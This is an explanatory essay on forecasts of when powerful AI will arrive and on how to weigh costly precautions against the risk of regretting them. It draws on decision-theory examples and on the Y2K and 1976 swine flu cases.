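# Short AI timelines and the risk of regretting precautions taken because of them

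## Short timelines and the decisions that depend on them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Companies, governments and research funders use these forecasts to decide which precautions are worthwhile. People with short timelines, who think powerful AI will probably arrive within about five years, often favour expensive precautions that start immediately, such as much tighter security at the companies building the strongest models, compulsory tests before release, limits on release, or slower development. Much of that spending may look wasted if powerful AI arrives decades later than they expect, but the loss may be far larger if it arrives on time and nobody has prepared.

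The choice would be hard even if forecasters agreed. But their answers range from "it already exists" to the next century, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they are not all forecasting the same event.

### What the dates refer to

Most public forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but the precise meaning varies a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, sets out eight related definitions. The most familiar requires AI to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A stricter one requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another covers only recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all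 or nearly all of the research that produces better AI.

Transformative AI, unlike AGI, is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, used the term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system could pass every test of AGI inside one company while the economy outside stayed much the same. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably within the company that developed it. Then people build it into widely used products. Later, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its adoption. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Because these stages can be years apart, a computer scientist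 who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The right precautions depend on the stage as much as on the year. A dangerous capability can do harm before it reaches the market, so Sarma and colleagues tie safety and security measures to the first stage, while labour policy can follow the third. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied greatly with their definition of AGI and the lead time they thought they had.

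The wording of a survey question alone can move forecast dates by decades. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts put two versions of a question about AI timelines to a pool of 2,778 AI researchers. One concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerned "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. The median dates were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time that economic deployment takes, but AI Impacts told respondents in both versions to consider only feasibility, not adoption. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled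 forecast.

### Forecasts current in December 2026

The shortest dates come from people who lead AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which could also do exceptional work such as creating new scientific theories or symphonies. In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg was still comfortable with that figure in September 2026 and thought it premature to declare AGI achieved, though some executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had done so.

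Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, now expects human-level AI sooner than he did. According to Tom's Guide, in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he gave five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and two to three years in October. He also acknowledged that some of the urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His definition is demanding. In January 2026, in remarks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus transcribed in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Hassabis required every cognitive capability people have, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics or found a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. That is close to Legg's full AGI, which would arrive in the early 2030s on Legg's own spacing between stages. The two founders'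 forecasts for roughly the same thing therefore differ by several years. Marcus accepts the January definition and expects nothing to meet it this decade.

OpenAI's date is for a narrower milestone. Daily Sabah reported that in June 2026 the company predicted AI systems would essentially design and train their successors, with little human involvement, by March 2028. A week earlier, Anthropic, its main rival, had called the same scenario plausible but uncertain. Both companies had just filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing, and critics saw their talk of danger and slowdown as marketing, or as an attempt to bring in regulation that would hamper competitors. The companies have a commercial reason to describe their products as nearly world-changing, but they also see unreleased models that outside forecasters do not.

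Surveys of researchers give much later dates. The RAND review relied on the medians from 2023, but AI Impacts collected newer answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, the median for high-level machine intelligence had come forward to 2042 and the one for automating every occupation to 2098. In 2016, the median for high-level machine intelligence was 2061. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and 1,580 were included in the analysis. Staff of the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts drew its names from conferences where those companies now publish less. The answers were also nearly two years old by the end of 2026.

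A more recent panel gives no earlier date, though it used a demanding definition of AGI. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panellists would agree that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, gave 2047.

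Forecasts for AGI are earlier when the definition is easier to meet. On the forecasting site Metaculus, whose criteria for AGI are easier to meet than most, Sarma and colleagues found that the community's median had fallen from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers using the loosest definition, a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, 22% thought such a system already existed and another 24% expected one within two years, yet 52% also said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and it is hard to know how much weight to put on it.

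Forecasters' recent record favours shorter timelines, at least for capabilities. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared predictions with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had expected progress to be much slower than it was, AI experts had made the same mistake to a lesser degree, and company leaders had mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd took part in this debate himself, arguing in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he counts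 his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. The evidence of the past 18 months therefore bears mainly on when capabilities will exist, and much less on when they will transform an economy. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of older predictions in which forecasters tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked, which should lower confidence in survey medians. The pattern rests on limited data, but the 2023 and 2024 medians for high-level machine intelligence, 24 and 18 years ahead, both fit it.

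### Why a median is not a deadline

A timeline is properly stated as a probability distribution over many years. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks advanced AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Half of the probability lies after that year, sometimes much later.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives unusually full distributions for when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and all three assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

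| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters work together and share a model, but while their medians are only a little over two years apart, their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Lifland's forecast could still have been reasonable even if there is no Automated Coder by 2050.

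A simplified version of their calculation shows why the range is so wide. It starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months, which gives May 2028. But the present uplift is disputed. A study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found values as low as 1.04, which METR thought too low because of who chose to take part. Anthropic's employees, in an internal survey, put it at about 4. With the other guesses unchanged, a starting value of 4 moves the date forward to autumn 2027, and a value of 1.04 moves it back to spring 2030. Uncertainty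 about the doubling time and the uplift required for the Automated Coder widens the range further.

Reducing a distribution to one year causes much confusion among readers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had to add a note to their widely read scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. For survey results, Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) proposes reporting two points on the distribution instead of the median. For the 2023 survey, these were a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

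People can err by assuming they have too much time as well as too little. Someone who hears "2050" from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts may conclude that there are more than 20 years to prepare. But those experts also gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039, if it arrives this century at all. Multiplying that by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039, though the product of two medians is only approximate. Most people would take a one-in-five chance of a disaster within 13 years seriously without staking everything on it.

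### Clark's question

In March 2025 Jack Clark, in *Import AI 405*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, put the problem in the form that later discussion has mostly kept. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and expected powerful AI to arrive soon, probably before the American presidential term that had just begun was over. Yet he was uneasy about recommending policies that would make sense only if that forecast was right. So far, he wrote, he had pressed for four kinds of action that would be useful on short and long timelines alike:

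- building up organisations outside the AI companies that can measure and evaluate AI systems;
- encouraging governments to monitor the economy more closely, so that they can see the changes AI brings;
- investing in chip manufacturing, electricity generation and similar capacity;
- investing more in the security of the companies that develop the most advanced AI.

Clark described these as minimal "no regret" actions. He expected them to help whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040, because each would either make institutions better at noticing and handling change or give companies the means to build and secure better technology.

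He worried that powerful systems might come sooner than that, towards the end of 2026 or in 2027. In that case, he said, the four actions would "almost certainly not" be enough. Very short timelines might call for more extreme measures, and these were the ones people would probably regret if the forecast proved wrong. He gave three examples of such measures.

The first was a massive increase in security at the leading laboratories, enough to reduce the chance of hacking or betrayal by insiders. It would make life extremely unpleasant for the people who work there, and on long timelines it would slow technological progress. It might also provoke a backlash, in which laboratories that had found the measures onerous later moved away from strict security.

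Clark's next example was a legal requirement that third parties test models before release. At the time, companies did this testing voluntarily. A mandate would add friction to development, and he thought it risked a similar backlash. He saw a preview of that backlash in the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

The last was to talk loudly about particular misuses of AI, and perhaps demonstrate them, to get policymakers' attention. If the misuses then failed to appear, the people who gave the warning would look alarmist, and officials might take later warnings less seriously. Clark also noted that describing a misuse may give someone the idea of trying it, a danger that does not depend on timelines.

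The precautions in these examples have two drawbacks. They immediately take money and time and slow work down. Later, people who accepted a precaution that seemed unnecessary become less willing to accept the next one. Clark raised the three measures because the minimal list looked too small, and he did not reject them. He said that he had no obvious answer and asked for a more open discussion of the tradeoffs.

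The first of his dates has now come. Whether his fear has come true depends on what he meant by "powerful AI systems", which he does not define in the essay. About a fifth of the researchers would say AGI is here under the loose definition in the Cybernews poll, but it is not here under Legg's or Hassabis's definition.

### Four possible outcomes

In the simplest version of the decision, people can act now or wait, and advanced AI may arrive early or late.

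| | Powerful AI arrives early | Powerful AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | Precautions are in place when the danger comes. They may still fail. | People bear the cost for years before the danger exists, and may have abandoned the precautions by the time it does. |
| **Wait** | The danger comes before anyone is ready for it. | People avoid the early cost and can prepare later with better knowledge, provided that they do prepare. |

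Whether AI arrives early or late depends on the precaution. If a company needs three years to secure its systems against a capable government, an arrival in two years is early, even though a law that takes six months to pass could still be ready in time. The relevant date is also when the particular capability the precaution guards against arrives, which may be well before AGI by anyone's definition.

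Clark's three costly measures belong in the top row, and the regret he feared is in that row's right-hand cell. His "almost certainly not" refers to the lower-left cell, where governments and companies have taken the minimal steps, put off the rest, and run out of time. He claimed that the four "no regret" actions would be worth taking in both columns.

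## What it means to regret a precaution

Regret usually means an unpleasant feeling about a choice that turned out badly, but decision theory uses the word for the gap between the result of the choice someone made and the result of the best choice, given how the world turned out. The statistician Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, preferred to call this gap a "loss" because he thought "regret" was too emotional and wrongly suggested that the person always finds out about it. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, keeps the word but uses it only as a measure of how far an action falls short of the best one.

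A person can regret a good decision in this sense, because regret depends on what happened afterwards, whereas a decision should be judged by what the person could have known at the time. A homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire would have been richer without it, and their regret is the amount of the premium, but the purchase was still sensible if the risk was real. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has nothing to regret in this sense, even though the decision was reckless.

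Regret also differs from the amount of money spent. If powerful AI arrives early and an expensive security programme prevents the theft of a company's models, the company has spent a lot but has no reason to regret it. If the company had saved the money and lost its models, its regret would be large. Blame differs from regret because it depends on what other people notice and whom they hold responsible.

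### When acting early has the better expected result

Suppose acting now is better if powerful AI arrives early, and waiting is better if it arrives late. Let A be the regret of having acted if AI arrives late, and N the regret of having waited if it arrives early. The other two combinations involve no regret. Let p be the probability of early arrival.

Someone who acts has an expected regret of (1 − p) × A, and someone who waits has an expected regret of p × N. Acting is better when

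p × N > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + N).

The action with the lower expected regret also has the better expected result, because in each state of the world the regret of both actions is measured against the same benchmark. The fraction A / (A + N) is a threshold, so people can disagree a good deal about the probability and still agree on what to do if their estimates all lie on the same side of it.

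Suppose a security measure costs a company 5 units a year and prevents a loss of 80 if powerful AI arrives in year 2. By then the company has paid 10, so it is 70 better off than if it had waited, and N is 70. Now suppose AI instead arrives in year 20, the measure turns out to have no value, and the company cannot end it sooner. The company has paid 100 for nothing, so A is 100 and the threshold is 100/170, or about 59%. If a review ends the measure after year 3, the company pays only 15, and the threshold falls to 15/85, or about 18%.

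Brendan Halstead's forecast of a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2029 lies between those two thresholds. If the danger comes from an Automated Coder, this forecast justifies the measure only if it includes a review. People who share a timeline may therefore disagree about a precaution solely because they disagree about how easy it will be to end.

The measure is usually worth more in the late case than the zero assumed here, because better security also stops ordinary theft. If it prevents 40 units of losses from theft over the 20 years, A falls to 60 and the threshold to 46%. If it prevents 100 or more, the company has nothing to regret no matter when AI arrives. Clark claimed this for the four "no regret" actions.

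AI that arrives in year 20 may be just as dangerous as AI that arrives in year 2. In that case, a company that waited could still prevent the loss of 80 by adopting the measure for only the last two years, at a cost of 10. The company that acted from the start pays 90 more for the same protection, so A is 90 and the threshold is about 56%. If a review ends the measure after year 3, both companies can adopt it in time for year 20, and A is still 15.

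This last figure assumes that people will be willing to take the precaution a second time, and Clark feared that they would not be. If the false alarm leads the company to refuse the measure when it is later needed, the company loses 80 on top of the 15 it spent, while the company that waited pays only 10. A rises to 85, and most of the advantage of the review disappears.

| Late case | A | N | Threshold |
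|---|---|---|---|
| Measure runs for 20 years and has no value | 100 | 70 | 59% |
| Measure runs for 20 years and prevents 40 of other losses | 60 | 70 | 46% |
| Review ends the measure after year 3 | 15 | 70 | 18% |
| Review ends it after year 3, and backlash prevents its return | 85 | 70 | 55% |

### Choosing without a forecast

Some people doubt that anyone can give a credible probability for the arrival of powerful AI. Minimax regret is a rule for making decisions without such probabilities. The decision maker works out the largest regret that each action could bring and chooses the action for which it is smallest. With two actions and two possible arrival dates, this means acting if A is smaller than N and waiting if A is larger.

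Declining to give a probability leads to the same choice as forecasting a 50% chance of early arrival. With p at one half, the expected regrets are A/2 and N/2, so the choice again depends on which of A and N is smaller.

The rule is a poor substitute for a forecast when people know something about when AI will arrive. Without a review, A is 100 and N is 70, so a company that follows the rule waits, even if it is 95% sure that AI will arrive in year 2. At that probability, the expected regret is 66.5 for waiting and only 5 for acting. With the review, the company acts even if it puts the chance of early arrival at 1%.

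Savage thought a "categorical defense" of the rule was out of the question. He gave the example of an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Because he allowed people to choose at random, a person following the rule would toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet, even though almost anyone at the time would have seen that betting against obsolescence was a sound investment.

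Savage still saw a use for minimax regret when the largest possible regret is small enough to bear, the alternatives risk much more, and people do not trust their own probabilities. The measure with a review nearly meets these conditions, since the company's largest possible regret is 15 if it acts and 70 if it waits. Without a review, both figures are large, and there is less reason to decide without the forecast.

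The rule is at least better than choosing the action with the least bad worst outcome. Savage imagined a person with a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder means a loss of 1 unit, while an accident means a loss of 10, so a person who looked only at worst outcomes would throw the old ladder away no matter how many tests suggested it was sound. An AI company that reasoned this way would keep a precaution whatever its evaluations found.

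Minimax regret has another weakness. Adding an option that nobody will choose can change the choice between the others, so whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) traces this problem back to the early 1950s. Suppose the review comes after year 10, so that A is 50 and N is 70. The company acts. Now add a long-term investment that gains 30 if AI arrives late and loses 200 if it arrives early. The best possible late result improves by 30, which raises the regret of acting to 80. The largest regret of waiting is still 70, so the company now waits, though it never intended to make the investment.

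If people can take a precaution in part, minimax regret leads them to do so. Manski shows that a planner who follows this rule and can divide a population between two treatments will divide it, to balance the two possible errors. In the example without a review, the company would adopt N / (A + N), or about 41%, of the measure. By the formula in Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), the company's largest regret falls from 70 to about 41. But this works only if costs and benefits both grow in proportion to the effort, and 41% of a security system may stop far fewer than 41% of attacks.

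### Why a successful precaution can look unnecessary

Even after the event, people may be unable to tell how much regret there was, because they see what happened with the precaution but have to guess what would have happened without it. A precaution that works also removes the most obvious evidence that it was needed. This is called the preparedness paradox.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, meaning that it will cause a disaster unless people act. People act, and no disaster follows. If the precaution was certain to work, this outcome was equally likely whether or not the danger was real, so the observer's estimate should stay at 50%. If the precaution had only a 60% chance of working, the estimate should fall to 0.3/0.8, or about 38%. If nobody had acted, the estimate should fall to zero. The most useful evidence therefore comes from places where people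 did little or nothing. The year 2000 computer problem and the American swine flu vaccination of 1976 both provide such evidence.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so people feared that on 1 January 2000 the programs would read the year as 1900 and fail. According to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004), companies and governments spent up to $500 billion on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong.

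Supporters of the work saw this as success. *Y2K aftermath* (Guenier, 2000) compared it to fire insurance. It argued that the real risk had been many failures in business systems rather than falling aeroplanes, that many such failures did occur, and that companies that had done nothing were lucky. An article in the computing journal Communications of the ACM argued that serious social disruption could have occurred without the repairs of the previous six months. It conceded that some of the new hardware was unnecessary, but counted better systems and more knowledgeable staff among the benefits. Such benefits reduce A in the threshold formula, because people keep them even if the danger was never real.

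Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued before 2000 that most organisations should "fix on failure" in response to Y2K, repairing ordinary systems only if they broke. The strongest evidence for this view is that countries and firms that prepared little suffered no serious failures. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Eastern European countries did almost nothing, and many small American firms were not ready. Defenders of the precautions replied that these countries had benefited from fixes developed elsewhere. Quiggin answered that, according to the official account, people had to check vast numbers of individual devices, which no foreign country could do for them, and that if borrowing fixes was enough, Australia could have done the same. His answer does not quite settle the point, since somebody had to develop the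 fixes first.

Quiggin also thought the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner had expected about 35% of failures to occur during that year, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000, but nobody reported any critical system failures. If Quiggin is right, much of the later spending was a bad decision as well as something to regret. However, the lack of reported critical failures is ambiguous evidence, because many organisations had already repaired their critical systems. Organisations that had not made these repairs provide better evidence.

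In *Y2K*, Quiggin returned to the question 25 years after the event and found that hardly anyone had changed their mind. In the comments, a software engineer recalled finding faults that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin agreed that critical systems had needed the work. His complaint was about cases like that of one government body, which had no date-critical systems but was advised to check even its microwave ovens.

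These positions are closer than they sound. Repairing critical systems probably prevented losses, and Italy's experience is not evidence against this, because Italy repaired some of those systems too. But it does suggest that checking nearly everything else achieved very little. Judging the $500 billion as a whole obscures this difference.

The verdict is missing partly because of how people expected to be blamed. As Quiggin points out, a manager who recommended waiting for faults to appear would gain little by being right and could face a lawsuit if a system failed. A manager who recommended checking everything could always credit the checks if nothing happened. Australia's programme cost an estimated A$12 billion across the economy, but the only official report on it was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

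### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. In March, David Sencer, the director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed making a vaccine and offering it to every American, and President Gerald Ford agreed. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), an account by two of the programme's leaders, puts the budget at $137 million and the number vaccinated at 45 million in ten weeks. The pandemic never came, and officials halted the programme on 16 December after finding what appeared to be too many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, among vaccinated people.

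The preparedness paradox cannot explain this quiet outcome. The vaccine reached only about a fifth of Americans, months after the outbreak, yet the virus did not spread among the unvaccinated either. The regret is therefore easier to see than in the year 2000 case, and it includes side effects as well as money. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the subject, reports one additional case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies about 450 cases.

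The threshold formula helps with the separate question of whether the decision was bad. Most members of the CDC's advisory committee later recalled in interviews that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Fifteen scientists polled in April and May put the chance of further outbreaks at 10%, according to Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody acted. The decision was defensible on money alone, because a programme costing $137 million would then have been worthwhile at a probability of about 2% if it prevented the entire loss, or about 9% if it prevented a quarter.

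The case for vaccinating everyone was weaker. At a probability of 10%, Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering the vaccine to the whole population would not give the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was economically justifiable if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. They published this at the end of September, before anyone knew how the winter would turn out, so it is a fairer test of the decision than anything written after December.

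The officials had not reasoned this way. In *Reflections*, the closing assessment of their history of the affair, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) report how one member of the advisory committee explained its logic. The member drew a four-cell table showing a pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a vaccination programme, and saw avoidable harm only where a pandemic came and there was no programme. That amounts to setting A, and therefore the threshold, at zero, so any possibility of a pandemic justifies vaccinating the whole country. Sencer and other senior officials were also proud of refusing to put a number on the probability of a pandemic. Without a number, they could not say how far the probability had fallen when the virus failed to spread. Dowdle writes that by early April the outbreak was beginning to look like an isolated event.

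Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that all-out action was a mistake on the evidence available at the time. Their main objection is that Sencer combined the decision to produce the vaccine with the decision to use it. Manufacturers had to start immediately, while they could still get fertilised eggs to grow the vaccine in, but nobody had to decide in March to inject it. Fineberg later made the same point in an interview with WNYC Studios, comparing producing the vaccine to buying insurance. The government could have stored the vaccine and begun vaccinations only after a second outbreak.

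Sencer and Millar reply that influenza might have spread faster than any vaccination campaign could follow, and that with lives at stake it is better to overreact. Kilbourne, who had been the leading scientific advocate of immediate vaccination, defends it in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006) as the best use of the science then available. Epidemic viruses often fade in summer and return in winter, so a quiet spring was weak evidence that the danger had passed. But some of the state officials who doubted the plan told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have organised and completed vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. If they were right, storing the vaccine until then would have kept most of the protection and avoided nearly all of the side effects. Making the vaccine was a reasonable precaution even though it turned out not to be needed, but giving it to tens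 of millions of people without a second outbreak is much harder to defend.

*Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* later put the number for Fort Dix at 1.2, meaning that each infected recruit infected about 1.2 others. A virus that spread so slowly in a crowded camp would probably have had difficulty spreading outside one. But nobody knew this in March 1976, so holding it against Sencer would be hindsight.

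Sencer lost the CDC post in February 1977, when a new health secretary took over. The year 2000 repairs cost far more, yet Quiggin found no comparable consequences for the people who had ordered them. The vaccination had produced identifiable patients and the pandemic had visibly failed to arrive, while most of the money spent on computers blended into ordinary maintenance. The CDC also lost some of its reputation. Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse it of crying wolf when it next proposed preventive medicine. That loss belongs in A, although it never appeared in the $137 million budget.

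## The argument that preparing too little costs more than preparing too much

The vaccine adviser who in 1976 saw avoidable harm only where a pandemic met an unvaccinated country was using an extreme version of an argument that is now common in AI policy. It runs like this:

1. If powerful AI arrives early and nobody has prepared, the damage could be catastrophic or irreversible.
2. If people prepare and AI arrives late, they lose only money and time.
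3. Preparation makes the damage less likely or less severe.
4. People should therefore plan for the short end of the forecast, even if they think a later date more likely.

As the threshold formula implies, people with different timelines can all accept this argument if the first loss is much larger than the second.

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues argue both for and against this reasoning. In favour of preparing, they list what could go wrong if transformative AI came in the early 2030s: companies might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, systems might fail where failure would do serious damage, regulation might be chaotic, and the country might fall behind better-organised rivals. If transformative AI came only in 2050, the country would merely have paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring, all of which are useful anyway.

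However, money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones, and premature or badly designed regulation also does harm. Sarma and colleagues name four such harms: compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, barriers to openly released models leave a few laboratories with more power, restrictions on current tools can block their use in defence, and some researchers never begin work they would otherwise have done.

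The two cases concern the downsides of different precautions. The first is about testing facilities and staff, and the second is mostly about compulsory rules, so both can be right. The review's advice fits this reading. It recommends that safety and security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, but the only downside it weighs against being caught unprepared is building evaluation facilities too soon. It considers aggressive near-term safety requirements sensible only if timelines are short.

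### Testing the premises

Some harms on RAND's list are graver than others. A legislature can fix chaotic regulation, and a country can sometimes regain a lost lead, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. The argument is therefore much stronger for precautions against irreversible harms than for preparation in general.

The argument also assumes that preparation works, which is least certain when AI arrives very soon. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. They take this as a reason to start immediately and favour quick steps, but it is also a reason to expect less from slow ones. In the earlier example of a security measure with a review after year 3, acting was worthwhile if the chance of early arrival was above 18%. If the measure had only a one-in-four chance of working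 in time, the chance of early arrival would have to be above 60%.

A precaution may also be aimed at the wrong danger. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the American government tried to regulate home taping in advance. The personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

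The weakest premise is that unneeded preparation wastes only money and time. The harms on RAND's list are spread over many people and often appear years later, whereas a disaster would be vivid and people would know whom to blame. Preparing too little therefore looks worse than preparing too much partly because its harms are easier to see. But harms that nobody can count are also easy to exaggerate. An industry that wants to avoid regulation can always cite inventions it would have made without it, and supporters of regulation can always cite a disaster that would have happened.

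Precautions can also create new dangers. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, note that the idea that caution protects people assumes regulators can eliminate a hazard without creating a significant new one. American agencies nearly created one in the late 1970s, when they considered banning nitrites in cured meat. Nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and nobody had found a single substitute that did everything they did. The agencies instead required less nitrite, combined with a form of vitamin C that blocks the carcinogens from forming. The amount of nitrite left in the meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level, without weakening the protection against botulism. A restriction on AI could create a similar danger if it stopped defenders from using a model to find weaknesses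 in their own systems while attackers used another model.

### No natural stopping point

Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the asymmetry to justify "almost any level of precautionary spending", because a supporter can defend each additional expense by pointing to a possible catastrophe. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a $1 billion measure breaks even if it reduces the probability of the disaster by 1 in 100,000. Nobody can measure such a small reduction, so neither supporters nor critics can show whether the measure is worth its cost.

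Winter and Bullock accept much of this conclusion. They argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on building up their ability to regulate AI later, as long as the measures place no more than a negligible burden on innovation. In their view, even a 5% chance of doing some good would justify the money many times over.

That limit protects AI companies but does little to help a government choose between measures. Experts are scarce as well as money, and Winter and Bullock themselves say that recruiting the necessary ones takes years. An expert who works on one measure is unavailable for another. If one measure reduces the risk ten times as much per expert as another, choosing the less effective one is a mistake, even if it looks better than doing nothing. The size of the possible disaster is a good reason for a large budget, but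 it doesn't show that any particular measure should be funded.

### Strong and weak forms of the precautionary principle

Environmental regulators have argued about the same question for decades under the name of the precautionary principle, broadly the idea that governments may act against a danger before scientists have established that it exists. The principle emerged in German law in the 1970s and later entered environmental treaties and the European Union's Maastricht Treaty, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015). Many national laws and constitutions now include it, as Gee points out in *More or less precaution?*. But it has no universally accepted definition, and versions differ mainly in how much scientific uncertainty can prompt action.

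The strong form of the precautionary principle prohibits any activity that might endanger health or safety unless its proponents can prove it is safe. Winter and Bullock object that this would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future, since every revolutionary technology brings some risk. They call it bad policy because it ignores the chance that regulation will do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. A ban can also fail the principle's own test, since a ban on nitrites, for example, might have endangered health too, and nobody could have proved that it would not.

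The weak form allows governments to act without proof but requires them to weigh the costs of acting against the costs of failing to act. The EU endorses a version of it, which its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI invokes. Winter and Bullock think the weak form could be compatible with their approach. It avoids the absurdities of the strong form, but only by leaving the difficult judgment to a cost-benefit analysis, in which people with different timelines will use different numbers.

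Some defenders of stronger precaution reply that catastrophes are a special case. If human extinction is an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs a very likely finite benefit. Winter and Bullock consider this sound in theory but doubt that it can guide government policy on AI. Restrictions in democracies might not lower the overall risk, because research would continue in authoritarian states. Powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could be as "infinite" as its risks.

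If both building AI and not building it carry some chance of an infinite loss, the expected loss of each is infinite, and comparing them gives no answer. People then have to compare the probabilities, which the appeal to infinity was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it still has a strong case for precaution, but that case depends on evidence about the probabilities.

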